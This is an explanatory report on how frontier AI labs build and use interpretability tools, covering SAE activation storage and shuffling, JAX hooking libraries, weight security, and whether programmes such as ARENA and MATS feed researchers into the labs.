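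Scale matters more for training SAEs. Suppose a researcher saves one layer's activations for a billion tokens, from a model whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers at each position, at 16 bits (two bytes) per number:

1,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 terabytes

The activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 70B over a billion tokens would fit on a few hard drives. Saving all 80 layers would take about 1,300 terabytes, and a lab may want far more than a billion tokens.

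By 2023, Anthropic had 100 terabytes of training data for SAEs, made up of 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each. A kilobyte holds only 512 numbers at 16 bits, so these activations came from a very small model. The same number of activations at a width of 8,192 would take up 1.6 petabytes for one layer. (Anthropic does not publish Claude's width, so this is only an illustration.)

Anthropic also had to shuffle the activations before training on them. It first did this on a single GPU. When the data no longer fit, it split the work among many jobs, but each job still read the entire dataset to write out its share, so 100 jobs would read 10,000 terabytes to shuffle 100 terabytes. Shuffling took hours at first and later took days.

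Anthropic's engineers found a better way to shuffle the data in a blog post from Jane Street, a trading firm, and extended it. Each job reads only its own slice, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order. The jobs still have to shuffle that hundredth, but this is a much smaller task, and they can repeat the process until each piece fits in one machine's memory. In Anthropic's example, where a job can hold 100 gigabytes, three passes are enough for a petabyte. The machines would read the 100-terabyte dataset three times instead of 100.

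For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reported training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. That is roughly five times as much data as for the first Gemma Scope, and about 6,700 times as much as in the 16.4-terabyte example.

SAELens avoids most of this work by shuffling a buffer of activations while it trains. This suits someone training a few SAEs. A lab that trains hundreds on the same model can run the model once, save the activations and reuse them. This is presumably why both labs stored so much.

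### Splitting a model or an SAE across chips

Labs use their own software to split production models across many chips, and hooks have to work with that software. Splitting does not by itself require a lab to write its own tool, since Garcon and NDIF both run hooks on split models.

An SAE can also be too large for a single chip. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, they had to split an SAE's parameters across several processors once they moved to commercial models. Anthropic had found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE with 10 million features and a width of 8,192 would have two matrices with 82 billion entries each. At 16 bits per entry, the matrices would take up 328 gigabytes and need five 80-gigabyte processors. Training would require more memory because it stores extra numbers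 for every parameter.

### JAX and Google's chips

TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens are PyTorch libraries, but Google DeepMind mainly uses JAX, Google's framework. PyTorch normally carries out a model's operations one at a time, so a Python function can run between two of them. JAX programmers usually first compile the whole calculation into one program, using the XLA compiler, which can target graphics processors or TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Ordinary Python code can't run between the operations of the compiled program.

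Even caching activations is awkward in JAX, according to the developer of jaxray, a small third-party JAX library. A PyTorch hook can add an activation to a list as a side effect of the run. In JAX, such side effects break compilation, so the function has to return the activation as part of its output.

In an April 2024 research update from Conmy, Nanda and their colleagues, János Kramár, an engineer at Google DeepMind, described how his team dealt with this. The team could label values in the model's code and use an existing tool, Harvest, to read or overwrite them. But Harvest needs the replacement value in advance, so a researcher who wanted to insert an SAE at every layer, with each change affecting the next, would have to run the model once per layer.

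Hook functions, which Kramár called callbacks, solve this problem. He noted that TransformerLens and Garcon both use them, but he found them clumsier than necessary. He preferred an ordinary Python loop that pauses the model at each point, hands over the activation and continues with whatever the researcher returns. He decided against running the model in a separate thread because JAX is not meant for that, and used greenlets, which can pause and resume a function within the same thread.

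nnsight's developers later replaced their intervention graph with a very similar design, though they could use threads because they worked in PyTorch. There is no sign that either team copied the other.

Compilation also causes a memory problem. The layers of a language model usually have the same structure, so JAX programmers often write them as a loop and compile the layer only once. If a researcher wants the MLP activations of one layer, the simplest method stores them for every layer, which in an 80-layer model takes 80 times the memory needed. Kramár solved this by passing a storage space through the loop and writing to it only at the chosen layer. In early tests on models of about 12 billion parameters, the programs compiled several times faster and ran about as efficiently as before.

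DeepMind has disclosed these problems, but Kramár did not describe experiments on Gemini, the company's production model. The team probably faces the same problems there, since JAX is DeepMind's main framework. Anthropic's position is less clear. In 2024 it listed experience with PyTorch and graphics processors as useful for its interpretability engineers. In 2026 it accepted experience with either PyTorch on graphics processors or JAX on TPUs. This suggests that Anthropic runs models on both kinds of chip, but it may just want engineers who know one system well and can learn another.

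### Private architectures and changing code

An outside library needs a description of the model's structure, such as a TransformerLens adapter. Outside maintainers cannot write one for Claude or Gemini because the labs have not published the details. Lab staff could write one privately, so secrecy does not explain why a lab would avoid the library.

A model that keeps changing is harder to work with. Interpretability researchers want hooks throughout code that other teams own, and Kramár wrote that the owners may need convincing. Researchers can copy the code, but their copy goes out of date as the other teams change the original. His team instead kept a list of small patches, each of which finds a piece of the model's code and replaces it with a version that has a hook. The program applies the patches when it loads the code, so the original files don't change.

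At Anthropic, interpretability research may be more closely connected to model development. In a January 2026 version of its advertisement, Anthropic mentioned an "Interpretability Architectures" project with Pretraining, the team that runs the first and largest stage of a model's training. The name suggests that the teams were testing model designs that would be easier to interpret. If so, the researchers would need tools they could change as quickly as the models.

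Some newer methods, such as Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, also need the lab's training software. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started each NLA from two copies of the model under study. A full copy writes the descriptions, and a copy that stops at the layer in question rebuilds the activation. They trained both copies first on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then together, with reinforcement learning for the copy that writes.

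Making an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 required training a full copy of the model and generating large amounts of text with it. None of the four outside tools does this. Anthropic almost certainly built on its existing software for training Claude and generating text with it, though the published account of the method does not identify the code.

### Protecting the weights

Interpretability researchers need closer access to a model than almost anyone else in a company. Someone who can read enough activations can recover the parameters, as the example of solving for a matrix from its inputs and outputs showed. In August 2026, a job board reposted Anthropic's opening for a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, who would be an early member of a new infrastructure effort. One project was a "hardened research environment" for experiments on the parameters of frontier models. The engineer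 would also help make access secure by default and ensure that researchers followed the company's rules on private data.

Anthropic has disclosed that it wants tighter security around this work, but it has not said that security is why it uses its own tools. The link is plausible because any library used in this work would run alongside the model's parameters, and a malicious update could try to copy them. SAELens's frequent releases would give a lab a lot of code to check, although the lab could approve one version and keep it for a year.

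A general ban on outside software is not a credible explanation for the labs' choice of tools, because they already use some. Anthropic's advertisements mention PyTorch and Kubernetes, which both started at other companies, and DeepMind built part of its tool on greenlet, an open-source library. Security review can still slow the adoption of a library and raise its cost.

Secrecy also causes a smaller, everyday problem with fixing bugs. Users of an open-source library normally report a bug by posting the model and the code that failed, which a lab employee working on an unreleased model could not do. She could fix the bug in a private copy, but would then have to merge every later release into it, which is the problem Kramár wanted to avoid. This is an inference, as no lab employee has publicly described such a case.

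### Engineers who build to order

The labs can also afford to write the tools they need. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. By April 2026 it was offering research engineers $315,000 to $560,000 a year. The bottom of that range is about $26,000 a month, four times what Neel Nanda's grant to TransformerLens provided for two developers.

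Anthropic also has a separate Research Tools team. According to the team's job advertisement, the company wanted engineers who would work directly with researchers, find out what was slowing them down and quickly build a fix. An outside maintainer with one or two colleagues cannot offer that to a single user. Anthropic also waited for an idea to show promise before investing heavily in infrastructure for it, so its engineers could start with a quick solution, as they did with shuffling, and replace it later.

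Lab engineers make the same mistakes as outside developers. OpenAI published explanations of GPT-2's neurons and later found that its software had used a slightly different version of GELU, a function inside the MLP. According to the notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the typical error in GPT-2 small's activations was 0.009, but one in a thousand was off by about 0.17 or more. The model's behaviour hardly changed, which made the fault easy to miss. TransformerLens's re-implementations of models had the same kind of problem.

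### Tools the labs released

The labs have released at least three interpretability tools of their own. One of them, Google DeepMind's *Mishax*, contains Kramár's patching system and his loop. It also includes an example for Gemma and a warning that careless patching can make code harder to maintain.

Penzai, also from Google DeepMind, is a JAX library that represents a model as a structure researchers can print, inspect and edit, so they can replace a part directly instead of attaching a hook to it. One Penzai tutorial spreads Gemma over a cluster of TPUs, looks for induction heads and patches intermediate values. Penzai therefore handles two of the obstacles above, JAX and models too large for one chip.

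OpenAI's Superalignment team made Transformer Debugger for small language models. A user can ask why GPT-2 predicted one word over another, and the program finds the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed. A server runs the model and a website displays the results, so people can explore a model before writing any code (OpenAI, *transformer-debugger*, 2024).

| Tool | Lab | Stars on GitHub | Copies (forks) | Last recorded change |
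|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishax | Google DeepMind | 134 | 8 | About mid-2025 |
| Penzai | Google DeepMind | 1,779 | 62 | 22 June 2025 |
| Transformer Debugger | OpenAI | 4,075 | 244 | 4 June 2024 |

Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. The counts date from 2025, though the one for Mishax may be slightly later. The source for Penzai's last change is Beam (2026), an automated tracker that classified the project as "dying" in May 2026.

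Few outsiders seem to have adopted Mishax. Google DeepMind's project had 19 recorded changes, 15 of them by Kramár, and no outsider had proposed one. Penzai attracted more interest, but the developer of jaxray, a competing tool, complained that Penzai required a new way of thinking about models and worked poorly with models written in other JAX libraries. Despite coming from a competitor, that criticism would matter to a lab with years of existing model code.

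Transformer Debugger was the most popular of the three and was active for the shortest time. OpenAI made its last recorded change 85 days after creating the public repository. In September 2025, awesome.facts.dev's *transformer-debugger* showed no changes for more than a year. Two of the tool's developers, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, had moved to Anthropic by May 2026 and co-authored the NLA paper. Their departure may have left the tool without a maintainer, but it isn't clear whether they left before or after work on it stopped.

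All three lab-built tools are less well maintained than those built outside the labs. A company's engineers can finish a project, publish it and move on, leaving nobody outside the company with the authority to take it over. But an inactive public copy is only weak evidence that a lab has stopped using the tool internally. DeepMind relied on Mishax for Gemma Scope and may still develop a private version.

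### What the newer outside tools make possible

Until 2026, labs faced a serious obstacle to using TransformerLens because it re-implemented every model. A lab would have had to rewrite its production model in TransformerLens's format and then prove that the copy gave the same results. TransformerLens 3, nnsight and interp-engine all work with existing model code, so this is much less of an obstacle now.

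nnsight fits a private model most easily because it accepts any PyTorch model. A lab with a production model in PyTorch could try nnsight on a small version without publishing anything or waiting for a maintainer. TransformerLens 3 expects a Hugging Face model, and interp-engine normally expects one that vLLM can run. Lin has also made interp-engine's tool for choosing a graphics processor work with private models, but the user identifies herself with a Hugging Face account key. That helps a company that keeps a private version of Llama there. A lab with its own model format and serving software would first have to write a connection to one of these systems.

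JAX remains an obstacle for all three. In the same comparison, the developer of jaxray wrote that JAX had no equivalent of nnsight for wrapping arbitrary models. Mishax comes close, but its users have to write patches for each model. The wrappers also don't help with storing and shuffling petabytes, training a copy of a frontier model or keeping the parameters secure. A lab that adopted nnsight would still need most of its existing infrastructure, and would mainly save the work of writing and maintaining the hooks.

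That saving is probably small for Anthropic, because it has had working hooks since 2021. An outside tool would make more sense for a lab starting an interpretability team with PyTorch models and few engineers. DeepMind's use of JAX is its best-documented reason for building tools in-house.

No lab has publicly reported an internal fork of TransformerLens, nnsight or SAELens, or a port to JAX. The known JAX port, *XLens* by dest1n1s, is an independent project inspired by TransformerLens and supports only a limited range of models. DeepMind's researchers knew TransformerLens well. Conmy and Nanda published TransformerLens pseudocode for their 2024 experiments on steering GPT-2 XL, although DeepMind's main framework was JAX. Readers outside DeepMind could follow the pseudocode regardless of which software had produced the results.

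## Have the tools reached the labs through the people trained on them?

A library can influence a lab that never installs it. People who learned interpretability on TransformerLens are used to caching all the activations from a run and patching them one at a time, and they may build the same functions into the software of a lab that hires them. János Kramár knew how TransformerLens's hooks worked when he designed Google DeepMind's tool, but he chose a different approach.

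Influence through people trained on the tools doesn't show up in published code, so it is easy to overstate. Almost anyone at a lab who once took a course could count as an example. The claim holds only if labs have hired a fair number of people who learned on these tools and those people work differently because of it.

### What students do with the tools

Callum McDougall founded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a four- or five-week course in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. In the TransformerLens README, Neel Nanda describes the course's interpretability chapters as "written in TransformerLens". Students write GPT-2 from scratch, then learn TransformerLens by looking for induction heads. Next, they reproduce Redwood Research's study of the John and Mary task, using direct logit attribution, activation patching and path patching, which limits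 a patch to the connection between two chosen parts of the model.

The course spends one week on interpretability, and that week also covers linear probes and SAEs. In summer 2026, ARENA added attribution graphs, and some participants reported that they and others finished only about half of the week's material. On average, participants rated their confidence in finding circuits 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.9 after it, but these ratings don't measure how well they could do the work. People also study the exercises independently online, so ARENA has probably taught many more people than have attended.

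MATS is a fellowship based in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a supervised research project instead of following a set curriculum, and their mentors may come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, told The Cognitive Revolution in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that interpretability made up about 26% of the programme.

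Mentors choose the projects, so the software fellows use varies. To apply to work with Nanda, a candidate spends ten hours on an interpretability problem and presents the results. Kidd said applicants could use AI or "do whatever", as long as they found something interesting. TransformerLens suits a short project on a small model, but nnsight would also work.

The main course connected with NDIF is David Bau's at Northeastern. In spring 2026, each team had a PhD student from outside computer science, one or more computing students and a mentor from Bau's lab. The teams chose a concept from the PhD student's field and studied how language models represent it. The schedule (Northeastern University, 2026) starts with the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into next-word scores, and students explore Neuronpedia in the second week of teaching. They later patch activations, train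 probes, look for circuits and write a paper intended for a major conference. nnsight is not on the schedule, but students very likely used it, because the class used NDIF's chat server and Bau's group develops the library. The course applies interpretability to other fields, and neither Northeastern nor NDIF appears to have published figures on students' later jobs.

### How many went to the labs?

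ARENA surveyed everyone who finished its two courses in 2026. On the last day, they were in the following positions:

| Position | January–February (29 people) | May–June (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time AI safety job agreed | None reported | 6 |
| In a hiring process | 4 | 6 |
| Applying for jobs | 14 | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 11 | 5 |
| Not planning to apply | None reported | 1 |

All six people with jobs had their offers before the course began. Of the ten who were in hiring processes, ARENA took credit for one in the first course and two in the second. It did not break the results down by employer, so they don't show what share went to frontier labs, or to interpretability teams there. A survey on the last day is also too early to measure hiring, since most participants were still applying or had yet to start.

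The two courses in 2025 had 28 and 27 participants, bringing the total for the four to 110. When ARENA (2025) advertised for applicants that autumn, it listed alumni at Apollo Research and METR, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and at the UK AI Security Institute, as well as some who had gone on to MATS. It named no frontier lab, though it presumably would have if many alumni worked at one. At least one 2025 participant, Liza Tennant, was a researcher at Google DeepMind by January 2026. She returned to ARENA to speak in the week on reinforcement learning, so her work at DeepMind may have little to do with interpretability.

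MATS has trained more people over a longer period. Kidd said in January 2026 that 80% of its 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but he counted independent researchers living on grants among them. A later MATS notice applies the 80% figure only to people who graduated before 2025. Neither figure shows how many went to the labs rather than to other employers.

A survey that MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025 does not reliably fill this gap. It drew 123 responses, about 28% of the 446 fellows, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The reported share at a frontier lab ranges from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort, which would add up to 86 of the 106 people in the table. About 101 of the same 106 would be at an AI safety organisation. The two groups can overlap, but MATS does not define "frontier lab" in the table, and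 86 of 106 is too high to accept without a definition.

The one figure from the employers' side comes from the *Anthropic Talent Report*, a recruiter's marketing document from January 2026. It lists MATS as the previous employer of five of Anthropic's 61 London staff (about 8%), the same number as for Meta. If the count is roughly right, MATS is a real source of lab staff, but the report covers all jobs and doesn't show how many of the five work on interpretability.

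### Three researchers who used TransformerLens first

Three people published work made with TransformerLens before they appeared at a frontier lab, and none of them had maintained the library.

Arthur Conmy was the lead author of the 2023 paper that automated the search for circuits. By April 2024 he was publishing with Nanda at Google DeepMind.

Wes Gurnee led *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which used simple classifiers restricted to a few neurons each to locate particular information inside models. Two years later he was the second author on Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

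McDougall's published work consisted of the ARENA tutorials. By January 2026, ARENA listed him as a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He continued to teach on the course and wrote new chapters for it.

All three also had a connection to Nanda, who co-wrote Gurnee's paper and leads interpretability research at the lab that Conmy and McDougall joined. He could have judged all three by working with them or reading their research, whatever software they used. Their use of TransformerLens may have brought them to his attention, or he may have been the reason they used it. The order of events fits the possibility that the library helped them into a lab, but it fits the possibility that mentorship did equally well.

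The software seems to matter less in one case that MATS advertises. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nina Panickssery's fellowship led to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which won an award at a 2024 conference. She then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. MATS does not say what software she used, but this kind of steering needs only an ordinary PyTorch hook.

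### Would the labs have hired them anyway?

Both programmes choose people who already have good prospects. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, and 27 people started it. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 8 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Kidd estimates that MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed its applications to individual mentors. The programmes look for programming ability and research experience, as the labs do, so their alumni would do better than average in the job market even if the programmes taught them nothing.

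In the MATS survey, 32 alumni credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three had 75 mentions in total, and MATS concluded that contacts and credentials mattered most. Learning a particular library could have contributed only to skills.

Employers may also want experience that these tools don't provide. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations hired very selectively. One of its six recommendations was to give trainees access to production codebases. A student who has patched GPT-2 in a notebook understands the method but has not worked with the large, changing codebase that a lab uses for its own model.

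Kidd has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that MATS makes a difference all the same. He wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient and could not find better options. Without such programmes, he suggested, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. That is a reasonable guess, but Kidd runs the programme and acknowledged that an independent analysis would be preferable. His argument also supports the value of mentorship more than that of any tool.

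The case for the tools is strongest for 2022 and most of 2023, when nnsight did not exist and, by Nanda's account, outsiders had very little other software of this kind. McDougall wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". Both men had reasons to praise the library, since Nanda created it and McDougall was supporting a request to fund it. Their account is still believable because Anthropic had not released Garcon. A teacher could have built a course on PyTorch's hooks, which were available throughout, but students would have spent more of their single week on bookkeeping. TransformerLens probably made interpretability quicker to teach and brought some people into the field earlier.

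### How to test the claim

MATS has the records for a good test of its own effect. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. For applicants to the empirical track, who do hands-on experimental research, it calculated a score:

score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S

R is research skill, T is technical ability and S is soft skills. Roughly the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors. Someone ranked 590th differs very little from someone ranked 610th, so MATS could follow people on both sides of the line and compare their careers. Most of those just above the line still won't have got a place, which the calculation has to allow for:

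effect of a place = (difference in lab hiring rates) / (difference in admission rates)

Suppose MATS admitted 10% of the people just above the cutoff and none of those just below it, and that 4% of the first group and 3% of the second later work at a lab. Dividing the one-point difference in lab employment by the ten-point difference in admission gives an estimated effect of ten percentage points for a place at MATS (0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10). This method would remove most of the selection bias, but MATS would have to track down applicants it had rejected.

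Testing whether the choice of software affects lab hiring is harder. ARENA could randomly assign half its students to learn with TransformerLens and half with nnsight. Detecting a difference between lab hiring rates of 5% and 10% by the usual statistical standards would require about 430 people in each group. At 27 people a course, that would take 32 courses in total.

A survey of interpretability staff at the labs would take much less work. It could ask which tool each person learned on, what they use now and which functions they have rebuilt. If the software built by people who learned on TransformerLens resembled it more than their colleagues' software did, that would be direct evidence of influence. The labs could publish a summary without describing their internal systems in detail.

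### What independent research gains and loses

Someone who moves to a lab can apply methods developed on open-weight models to a production model. They can also keep teaching, and so share some of the lab's experience with people outside it. Nanda, Conmy and McDougall, who do interpretability research at Google DeepMind, all spoke to students at ARENA in January 2026.

But independent groups lose researchers they find hard to replace. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000 a year. He recalled that research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought the pay might have risen since. Some nonprofits, such as METR, pay much more, but they can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Labs also attract researchers with access to better models, though Kidd thought researchers could do excellent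 interpretability work without them.

People trained for safety research may also end up making models more capable. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three who had completed the full programme reported working on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described a job there that combined pretraining with alignment. Two people are too few to show a trend. Knowledge of interpretability could also be useful on a pretraining team.

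New applicants can replace some of the people who leave. Kidd said that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the AI safety field grew by about 25%. But he also said that organisations struggled to find people who could soon lead projects and manage others. When a lab hires a researcher who can already do that, a newly trained student can't immediately replace them, and independent groups also lose someone who could have trained new researchers.
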